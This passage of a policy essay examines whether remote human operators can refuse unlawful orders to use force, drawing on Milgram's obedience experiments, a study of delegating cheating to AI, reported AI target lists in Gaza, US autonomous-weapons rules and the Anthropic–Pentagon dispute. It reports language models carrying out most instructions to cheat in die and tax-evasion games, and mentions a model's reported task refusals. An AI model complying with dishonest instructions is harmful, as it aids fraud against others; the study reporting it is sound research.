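An operator who sees a live picture of the people in front of the machine also has information that a launch crew lacks. He can tell that a crowd is unarmed, and he can suspect that an order to shoot it is unlawful without a briefing on foreign policy. But a ruler could remove that advantage by having the system built to show operators only a location, a code and a request to confirm.

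## One person at a distance: obedience experiments and AI target lists

A soldier facing a crowd can hear people pleading, may see someone he knows, and can tell when the comrades beside him are reluctant. A remote operator is away from the scene, even with a good camera. No published study seems to have compared how often soldiers and remote operators refuse the same unlawful order. The closest evidence comes from experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram varied how near participants were to a victim, to the authority giving the orders, and to other people who refused.

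### Milgram's variations

*The Perils of Obedience* describes the basic version of Milgram's experiment. A volunteer played a "teacher" who tested a "learner" on pairs of words. For each wrong answer, an experimenter told the teacher to press the next of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. He demanded to leave at 150 volts, screamed at 285 and soon afterwards fell silent. Psychiatrists had predicted that about one person in a thousand would go to 450 volts, but 25 of the first 40 did.

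Milgram ran 23 versions, most with 40 people and some with only 20. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the results against his handwritten summary sheets. Across the 21 versions in which obedience meant going to 450 volts, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) went that far. Obedience rates varied widely among the versions most relevant to an operator.

| What Milgram changed | Went to 450 volts | Share |
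|---|---|---|
| Learner in another room, no voice | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in another room, voice audible | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two other teachers (actors) refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Two other teachers (actors) urge him on | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
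| Someone else presses the switch; the subject reads out the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |

In Milgram's experiments, distance from the victim made people more obedient. One man in the version where teachers could not hear the learner's voice said he began to forget there was somebody in the other room. An operator watching through a camera would fall somewhere between that man and the teachers who sat beside the learner, because he can see the crowd without being seen. Milgram suspected that people find it easier to hurt someone who is not watching them.

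Distance from the authority, by contrast, reduced obedience. When the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, obedience fell to about a third of its usual level. Several people gave weak shocks while assuring him that they were raising the voltage. An operator whose console logs every decision could not cheat like that. Milgram also noted that the experimenter could often get a defiant subject to continue by coming back into the room, and a ruler can similarly send an officer to sit beside the operator.

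Two colleagues who urged the subject on raised obedience by ten points over the version with an audible voice, and two who refused lowered it by more than fifty. Soldiers in a line push one another both to obey and to refuse, but judging by these figures, their company helps the refuser more, and a lone operator doesn't have that help.

In another version, three teachers, two of them actors, each proposed a shock level and the lowest was used, so any of them could hold the level down. The actors kept raising their proposals, but only 7 of 40 subjects let the shocks reach 450 volts. This is weak evidence for giving several people a veto, because the experimenter was not ordering higher shocks. When he left the choice to a single teacher, only 1 of 40 reached 450 volts.

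In the version of the experiment where participants only read out the words and someone else worked the switch, nearly all of them continued, and they said afterwards that the man at the switch was responsible. The mandated operator is legally the man at the switch, because the machine waits for his approval. But if the machine finds the target, aims and fires, he may feel like the reader. If he refuses as rarely as those readers did, a ruler gets his approval on the first request more than nine times in ten. Designers and lawmakers can influence which role he feels he has, for instance by making him state in his own words whom he is allowing the machine to shoot.

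These percentages are imprecise. With 40 people, a measured rate of 22.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 38%. Haslam and colleagues pooled the versions and found that eight factors independently predicted obedience. These included every factor discussed here except pressure to obey, which fell just short of statistical significance. But the effects of rebellious peers and of merely assisting were each tested in only one version, so pooling cannot make them much more certain.

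### Would people still obey, and did they believe it?

Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2006 with 70 adults. As described in *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009), he stopped each session at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, because 79% of Milgram's subjects who passed that point had continued to 450 volts. In Burger's basic version, 70% were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in the 1960s, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. If 79% of those people had also continued to the end, about 55% of all subjects in that version would have reached 450 volts.

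Burger had some subjects first watch another teacher refuse, but unlike in Milgram's experiment, this did not significantly reduce obedience. Burger's procedure was weaker, because it used one rebel instead of two, and the rebel quit before the learner had demanded to leave. The result still suggests that a single refusal may not lead anyone else to refuse, which fits the cascade model, where most chains of refusal stop early.

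Critics have also asked whether Milgram's subjects believed the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) describes an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In Murata's analysis, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts in 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment. Perry told PsyPost, in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*, that the subjects made commonsense judgments and did not obey automatically.

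If she is right, people who are sure that the harm is real refuse more often than Milgram's totals suggest. An operator who watches clear video would then be more likely to refuse than one who sees a dot on a map and can tell himself that the dot may not be a person.

Another possible explanation for Murata's figures is that people who had just gone to 450 volts had a reason to say afterwards that they had never believed in the shocks. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, argue that disbelief cannot easily explain how subjects behaved in the original experiments or the many replications. A reanalysis described in Scientific American also found that subjects overwhelmingly told Milgram they had believed in the set-up, and their sweating and trembling are hard to explain if they had not. Disbelief probably raised the obedience rates somewhat but did not account for most of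 the obedience.

Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*) accept that people went to the end but doubt that obedience is the right word. They think subjects cooperated because they identified with the experimenter and believed they were helping science. With Joanne Smith, they had people rate how strongly 15 of the experiment's versions would lead a subject to identify with the experimenter or with the learner, and the ratings correlated with the results. The experimenter's bluntest order also worked badly. In Milgram's article, when the experimenter tells a medical technician that she has "no other choice", she replies that she is there of her own free will and stops.

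This account makes the choice of operator more important. A ruler does not need an operator who obeys any order if he can find one who believes the people in the square are terrorists. An operator who only fears his boss could be less reliable than either.

Milgram's experimenter could neither punish nor reward anyone, and Milgram expected a general to have much more authority. But a leader who wants to clear a parliament may have lost the trust that people place in a professor running a memory study. So we cannot use the experiments to estimate the refusal rate q for a real order. They are better evidence of how that rate changes when the victim, the superior or the comrades are closer or further away.

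### Telling a machine to cheat

An operator receives orders from a superior and passes them to a machine. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied both steps in 13 experiments that involved cheating for money instead of violence.

In the first of their main studies, 597 people each had ten private die rolls to report and earned one cent for every point reported. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. About 75% were honest when they had to write down the number the machine should report for each roll. Honesty fell to about 50% when people chose a set of examples to train the machine, and to about 15% when they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801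 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

People were evidently more willing to have a machine cheat when they did not have to spell out the cheating, and the same may be true of force. An operator who must approve "fire on the 40 people at the east gate" has to face what he is doing, while one who approves "restore access to the building, priority high" can leave the shooting to the software. Either approval would satisfy a law that requires a human to authorize the use of force, unless the law also specifies what the operator must approve.

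In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and people did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans. Human agents had a financial incentive to comply, but they carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully in this study and a later one on tax evasion. Four language models released in 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax study. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it, and newer models may behave differently.

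These results give the mandate some support, since most people refused a dishonest instruction with no comrades present and at some cost to themselves. But only cents were at stake, and no superior was watching. Köbis and colleagues also let people choose an agent after looking at its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, as a ruler does when he selects operators, and picked fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans.

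### Target lists in Gaza

Since October 2023 the Israeli military has used software to help choose targets in Gaza on a large scale. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer, who called himself a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to check that the target was a man.

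The Israel Defense Forces replied that they do not use an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives". They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. No outsider has published an examination of the system, but the six officers' accounts agree on the main points. In early 2023, an officer who ran AI work in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence branch, also publicly described software that starts from known militants and finds others like them. He stressed that people made the decisions. Both sides say that there was a human check, so the dispute is mostly about how substantial it was.

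If the reported figures are right, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Requiring a human to authorize each name would have kept very few people off the list and taken very little labor.

Abraham's sources also explained why some officers liked the system. One said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he added. "And that made it easier." The machine's lack of emotion might prevent a revenge killing, but it also removed some of the difficulty of killing.

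Other armed forces have moved in the same direction. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a US targeting officer using Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in images and other data, thought he could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. The same year, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found that the 18th Airborne Corps aimed to match, with about 20 people, a targeting operation that had used about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These results came mostly from exercises, and the corps had an interest in showing them off. But such a reduction would also leave far fewer people who might notice something wrong.

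In Ukraine, some attack drones can lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch alone, so jamming the radio link does not save the target. The pilot's last chance to refuse comes when he locks on. According to Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher can attack without human intervention, but a human normally supervises them, and it is unclear whether either side has used them without supervision.

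Language models have since been added to these systems. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, writes that the 2026 war on Iran and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon revealed how widely the US military uses language models. She adds that it is unclear how far armed forces have let language-model agents, which plan and carry out several steps on their own, combine battlefield data.

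### Seeing what the system shows

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, including what one can see. People miss things the machine did not flag, and they follow its advice when other information shows the advice is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit who could always check a set of accurate gauges. Students with an automated aid caught only about 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without an aid caught about 97% of the same events. Students with the aid also often followed recommendations that the gauges contradicted.

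In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had emphasized trusting the system. Time pressure and trust in the software tend to reinforce each other, because a person who has 20 or 45 seconds can check little beyond what is already on the screen.

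Training can reduce the bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about identifying aircraft with AI advice. They found that people with a little knowledge of AI trusted it too much, but this effect leveled off among those who knew more.

More knowledge helps less if the operator has nothing to compare the screen with. Davidovic explains how this happens when a language-model agent combines the data. A commander tells the agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. The agent decides which cameras to consult, which readings to discard and whether two conflicting speeds belong to the same vehicle, then presents a probable answer with reasons. The human judges that answer, but the agent has already made most of the judgments behind it. She concludes that such agents are incompatible with human judgment in lethal operations, at least for combining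 data and managing a battle. Her argument covers only a subset of AI agents, not every program that sorts images.

An operator may never learn that he has a reason to refuse. Someone who controls the software could have it label protesters as armed, leave out the children, or rank the crowd by a threat score that nobody can explain. A soldier on the corner can see that the people are carrying umbrellas, but an operator who trusts the label will approve the target in good faith. A law could require raw video, a second source and a minimum time for each decision, but an operator cannot easily tell whether the video is complete.

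### Evidence that distance does not stop people from refusing

Military drone crews watch people through cameras from thousands of miles away, and some have suffered for it. Brandon Bryant, a former US Air Force sensor operator, has described seeing what he believed was a child run into a building just before his crew's missile hit it. In 2015 he and three other veterans of the drone program wrote to President Obama protesting it. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators and reported in 2014 that 4.3% had symptoms meeting the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is lower than most estimates for troops returning from combat, but high for people who were never in danger. A study of Air Force medical records found that, after adjusting for age, past deployments and similar factors, drone pilots had about the same rate of mental health problems as pilots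 of crewed aircraft.

Killing through a screen therefore still distresses at least some operators, but distress is a poor predictor of refusal. Milgram's obedient subjects reported slightly more tension than the defiant ones, and Bryant went public after leaving the service.

In *Rise and Kill First* (2018), the journalist Ronen Bergman describes a case in which a single remote person stopped an attack. In January 2003, after a suicide bombing in Tel Aviv, Israeli leaders wanted to bomb a building in Gaza while people were inside, whoever they were, and needed Unit 8200 to confirm that somebody was there. A young lieutenant decided that the order was plainly illegal and withheld the confirmation. The attack did not go ahead, and the army removed him from his post. He succeeded because he withheld information that nobody else supplied in time, which is the situation a well-designed mandate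 would try to create. In September 2014, 43 reservists of the same unit publicly refused as a group to take part in surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories, but their refusal did not stop the surveillance.

Distance can also make people calmer. Frightened soldiers fired at civilians in Beijing without an order, and an operator in no danger does not have that excuse. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner during a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded the plane climbing, but frightened crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. Safety does not guarantee good judgment, however. In February 2010 a drone crew in Nevada watched a convoy in Afghanistan for hours and played down signs that children were present. Helicopters then attacked the convoy, killing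 at least 15 civilians. A US investigation called the crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, draws on failures like these to argue that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his anger. Real soldiers are biased, tired and frightened, so he expects that machines will eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. He also says that critics imagine killing as face to face, which it mostly no longer is. He argues that the laws of war do not require compassion, that anger and stress in combat do more harm than compassion does good, and that compassion sometimes leads to bad outcomes.

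He is persuasive about mistakes, since people misjudged what was in front of them in nearly every experiment and accident above. But he is writing about soldiers who are trying to obey the law, under commanders who want them to. Greater accuracy does not protect the intended victims of a criminal order.

Heller also argues that humans, not autonomous weapons, make the decisions, and that they do so when they choose which kinds of people and objects the machine will attack. If that is so, a ruler needs cooperation mainly from the people who make those choices, perhaps months before any crowd gathers. An operator who approves a single strike is then completing a decision that others have mostly made.

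Heller is most persuaded by the objection that replacing soldiers with machines lowers casualties and so makes it easier for democracies to go to war. He thinks critics understate this objection. The same reasoning applies to force at home. A leader risks much less by using an operator in a distant room than by sending soldiers into the streets, even if the operator is as conscientious as the soldiers would have been.

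## Human-judgment rules for US military weapons, 2012 to 2026

The US military has had a written policy on weapons that choose their own targets, Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. The directive has never required a human to approve each use of force, though people often describe it as a human-in-the-loop mandate. In 2026 an AI company, the White House and a group of senators each tried to change the terms on which the military uses these weapons. Whether their rules preserve the check soldiers and police once provided because they could refuse depends on how many people must agree, who picks them, how many weapons one decision covers, whether the rules apply inside the United States, and who can set the rules aside.

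### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its stated aim was to limit failures, such as human error, faulty code and hacking, that could lead to "unintended engagements". That aim does not cover an attack on a parliament ordered by a president, because the attack would be intended.

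The main rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps that phrase. American officials have left "appropriate" flexible on purpose. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, they argued that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that human judgment does not require manual control.

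Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he explains that the words "human in the loop" do not appear in it, and that the omission was intentional. The directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, and that decision can come well before the shot. His examples show how much one decision can cover:

- The Phalanx, a gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980, normally fires under human control. When too many missiles approach at once, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode. The human judgment lies in the commander's decision to use the gun and the operator's decision to switch.
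- A future missile could look for its own target after launch, with no way to call it back. A commander would authorize the attack and an operator would launch the missile.
- A future drone aircraft could fly a mission against enemy bombers and fire whenever it identified one. The commander who sent it would have supplied the judgment.

In the last example, one commander's decision covers every shot on the mission. The directive does not limit how many aircraft he may send, and it does not require anyone else to agree.

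Horowitz wants officials to discuss who is responsible for the use of force rather than whether a human is "in the loop," because even today's guided missiles fly without continuous supervision. This makes sense in a war at sea, where the enemy may jam communications and the targets are warships. It would be a poor rule in a city, where a commander could authorize a day's operation in the morning and no one would have to approve what the machines did after that.

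Under the earlier model, requiring both a commander and an operator to agree, as in the missile example, would add little protection. Suppose 95% of the people eligible for each role would refuse an order. A ruler who could ask up to sixty people for each role would fill both roles about 91% of the time, compared with 95% if he needed only an operator.

The directive requires several senior officials to approve certain types of autonomous weapon, but not each use of force. Two presidentially appointed undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct two extra reviews of these weapons, one before formal development and one before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reported. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen are exempt from the extra reviews, so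 adding one operator makes a weapon easier to field.

The definition also leaves out most of the targeting software described in the previous section. Under it, a system that proposes targets and waits for a person to approve them is not an autonomous weapon, even if the person spends only 20 seconds on each. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the whole software-driven process, from finding a target to striking it, should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

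The directive binds only the Defense Department. Armed agents of the Department of Homeland Security, who work mostly inside the country, follow a separate AI policy. It forbids them to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches and seizures, but MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. The officer must consult colleagues, record the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy, but one appointed official can now suspend the department's own rule that a person must share in the decision to arrest someone.

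### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The deputy secretary of defense approved the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and a later deputy secretary could replace it in the same way. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the risks of autonomous weapons and noted that it was valid only for a limited period. Pentagon directives normally come up for review every ten years.

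On June 5, 2026, President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and shortened the time between later reviews to one year. One purpose was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Gallego. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes the memorandum as calling for autonomous weapons that respect the chain of command, with commanders personally accountable. Such weapons would still obey the president, who is at the top of that chain.

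A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He was worried about American troops, allies and civilians in host countries, so he had in mind a malfunction or a mistaken strike abroad.

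In late July, an article in Just Security described the update as pending and asked for clearer definitions. The 90 days ran out on September 3. By early December the Pentagon had given no clear public sign of issuing a new version, so the 2023 text presumably still applies.

### Limits in a contract

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 Hegseth demanded that the company drop both limits, and it refused.

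The limit on fully autonomous weapons would have preserved little of the check once provided by soldiers and police who could refuse, because it would still have allowed a machine that waits for one operator's approval. When Amodei refused, he mainly argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, although he has warned elsewhere about armies that cannot refuse.

The limit on surveillance may matter more to the check than it seems to, because a ruler who wants a few loyal operators first has to find them. In the earlier model, his tests of loyalty were imperfect, but a government that could search everyone's messages and movements would have much better ones.

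The phrase "all lawful purposes" leaves open who decides what is lawful. In Seoul, a deputy police chief with legal training told colleagues that the president's decree had legal force, and the police then blocked the parliament. But the Pentagon also has a reasonable case, since voters elect the president and Congress but not the managers of a software company, and an army needs to know that its tools will work during a battle.

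Anthropic and the Pentagon describe the limits differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the company's two limits, which evidently still allowed a lot of military work. American forces used Claude to support operations in the war on Iran even after the talks collapsed. They had reportedly used it in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera.

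In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label ended Anthropic's military contracts and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

In the earlier model's terms, the Pentagon met a refusal and could ask another supplier. If each of four suppliers independently had an even chance of refusing a demand, at least one would accept about 94% of the time. Punishing the first supplier to refuse, as a ruler does when replacing officers for refusing, probably makes the others more likely to accept. The June memorandum made such punishment general policy. It told the defense secretary and the heads of other agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy, and it limited any waiver to one year.

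Suppliers can refuse more easily than soldiers can. Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but in November it still raised $81.3 billion in what was then the largest stock-market listing. Major Harold Hering was discharged from the Air Force after asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and he became a truck driver.

### The two lawsuits

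The Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations. She found that the law did not authorize it and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Neomi Rao, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government argued that Anthropic's software was "subject to manipulation" by the company. It had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of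 Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also considered the model's reported refusals of tasks, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems. It rejected Anthropic's arguments that the law required the government to find malice and that the designation violated the company's rights to free speech and due process.

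As a result, a supplier that acts out of conscience can receive the same designation as one that acts for a foreign power. The free-speech argument succeeded in San Francisco against the first designation but later failed in Washington against the second.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch,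 and thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had announced no decision by early December.

Even a complete victory would only let Anthropic sell to the government again, without giving the company a say in how the Pentagon uses autonomous weapons built on other companies' models.

### The bills of 2026

Several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, responded with bills. The most successful was a proposal that Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on June 8. Within two days, the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee had put most of it into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets defense policy. The draft also includes large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Arms Control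 Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft.

The committee's text would put the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment into law. It would also require systems to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene, shut them down or take manual control. Each system would have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets.

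These requirements describe a human on the loop, which means the weapon can fire even if the operator hesitates. But an operator who can stop machines during an operation can react to what he sees on the screen, unlike one who only approves missions in advance. The records could help a court convict someone later, but they could also show a ruler which operators had pressed the stop button.

The draft requires weapons to comply with international law, including treaties and the laws of war, and with the military's own policies and rules of engagement. This list was evidently written with foreign wars in mind, not domestic deployments. Inside the United States, troops normally operate under separate rules for the use of force, and the main legal limits on them come from the Constitution and domestic statutes. Those limits would still apply. The Arms Control Association also finds the text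 less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

Along with setting these limits, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It gives the testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds, so the military might follow the rules on paper without much testing.

The table compares the committee's text with the directive and with Anthropic's limits.

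| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Anthropic's two limits | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who must consent | No fixed number; one commander can be enough | One operator would satisfy the weapons limit | No number reported; operators supervise and can stop the weapon |
| Who picks them | Military superiors | Military superiors | Military superiors |
| Weapons per decision | No limit | No limit reported | No limit reported |
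| Use inside the US | No separate rule | No mass surveillance | Some limits on surveillance |
| Who can set it aside | Deputy secretary of defense | The Pentagon, by changing supplier | Congress, by passing another law |

The separate bills overlap. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would write limits much like Anthropic's into law and keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced on June 2, would ban AI from both launching and targeting them. Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the HALO Act, and the House has a Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that the Kelly provision aims to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

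The Arms Control Association's account of the Senate bills mentions no required number of consenting people, no independent body to appoint them and no cap on the weapons that one decision may cover. News coverage often leaves out waivers and end dates, so their absence from the account is weak evidence that the bills lack them. The omission is better evidence that the bills require no set number of people. A rule that twelve people must agree before a drone fires would be the most striking provision in any of these bills, so a reporter would be unlikely to leave it out.

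Current law only states a policy on the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions, in Section 1638 of the 2024 defense act. The committee's draft would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", though the president would still make that decision alone.

### The defense bill and the new command

The House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In late November the two chambers were still negotiating a final text (Huber 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with the defense spending bill (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). Congress had published no final version by early December, so the public could not yet know whether the provisions on autonomous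 weapons would survive.

Democrats won both chambers in November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that they will control the committees from January 3, 2027, and that Reed is in line to chair the one that adopted his text. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses, including all the separate bills, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. They would have more votes, but President Trump, who ordered the Pentagon to remove barriers to deployment, could veto it.

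The Pentagon is reorganizing around these weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The article cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, which helps explain why few lawmakers want to slow the technology.

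The command does not exist yet. Hegseth's memorandum directs officials to prepare it by October 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its commander. The budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. The Senate committee's draft would authorize a similar command with its own budget line and dedicated career fields, but the House version does not include one.

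A command like this would change the pool of willing operators. Today the people who operate armed drones are spread across the services, under many commanders with different habits. If the military created a separate career for them, a few senior officers would decide whom to recruit, train and promote. Those officers might choose well, and a professional corps might develop strong norms against following unlawful orders. But the Air Force, which has such a corps for its nuclear missiles, screens out people who seem unlikely to turn their keys. A president who wanted obedient operators for use at home would also know where to find them. Nothing in the published plans suggests that anyone intends this, and the Army's guidance for its own part of the reorganization covers artillery, combat vehicles, resupply and reconnaissance in ordinary warfare.

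### Error, blame and refusal

These rules deal with error and accountability, and none seems meant to give enforcers a veto over a political leader. The testing, the fail-safe mechanisms and the incident repository that the Senate committee wants are there to address error, while the records and the repeated insistence that a human remains responsible are there for accountability.

Most critics who want stronger rules worry about the same problems. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that the steps Congress is taking leave important gaps in civilian protection. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asks for rules that protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. These are good reasons for a law, but a military could meet all of these demands and still have just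 one carefully chosen person approve each attack.

Someone could object that the drafters' purpose doesn't matter, because an officer who thinks an order is criminal could use a rule about error as his excuse for refusing it. He could say that the system had not passed its tests for crowded streets, or that he had too little information to exercise appropriate judgment. Rules with many technical conditions supply many such excuses. Gallego's question about preserving operators' judgment would also help such an officer, although Gallego asked it for a different reason.

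The excuse fails if a superior rejects it. Under the directive and, as far as reports show, the committee's text, the officer's superiors decide what level of judgment is appropriate, and they can give the task to someone else. Neither text is reported to protect an operator who declines. Congress could weaken any of these provisions, as it has weakened older limits on using soldiers at home.

Anthropic's limits came closest to a political veto, because the company was outside the chain of command and the president could not fire its managers. But his government could stop buying from Anthropic and tell its other contractors to do the same.

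## San Francisco's police robots and the Posse Comitatus Act: how such rules are undone

In late 2022 San Francisco came close to letting police kill with a remotely controlled robot if a senior officer approved. The city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, voted for the rule but reversed itself a week later. The Posse Comitatus Act, a federal law that keeps soldiers out of ordinary policing, has been in force since 1878, but a federal judge found that the Defense Department violated it on a large scale in 2025.

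### One week in San Francisco

A California law, Assembly Bill 481, requires police to get their local elected body's approval for a written policy on military-style equipment. San Francisco's police therefore had to disclose that they wanted to use robots as a deadly weapon, which led to public hearings, according to the local news site 48 Hills (2024). An officer steers the robots from a distance, often to inspect suspected bombs, and the robots do not choose targets. In 2016, Dallas police had killed a gunman by sending a robot to him with explosives.

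The draft allowed police to use lethal force with a robot only when somebody was in imminent danger of death and the risk outweighed any other force option (Axios, *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force*, 2022). Assistant Chief David Lazar cited the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas as a possible case. On November 29 the supervisors approved the policy 8–3, after adding an amendment requiring one of two high-ranking police leaders to authorize each use (Morris, *San Francisco to Allow Police to Use Robots with Lethal Force*, 2022).

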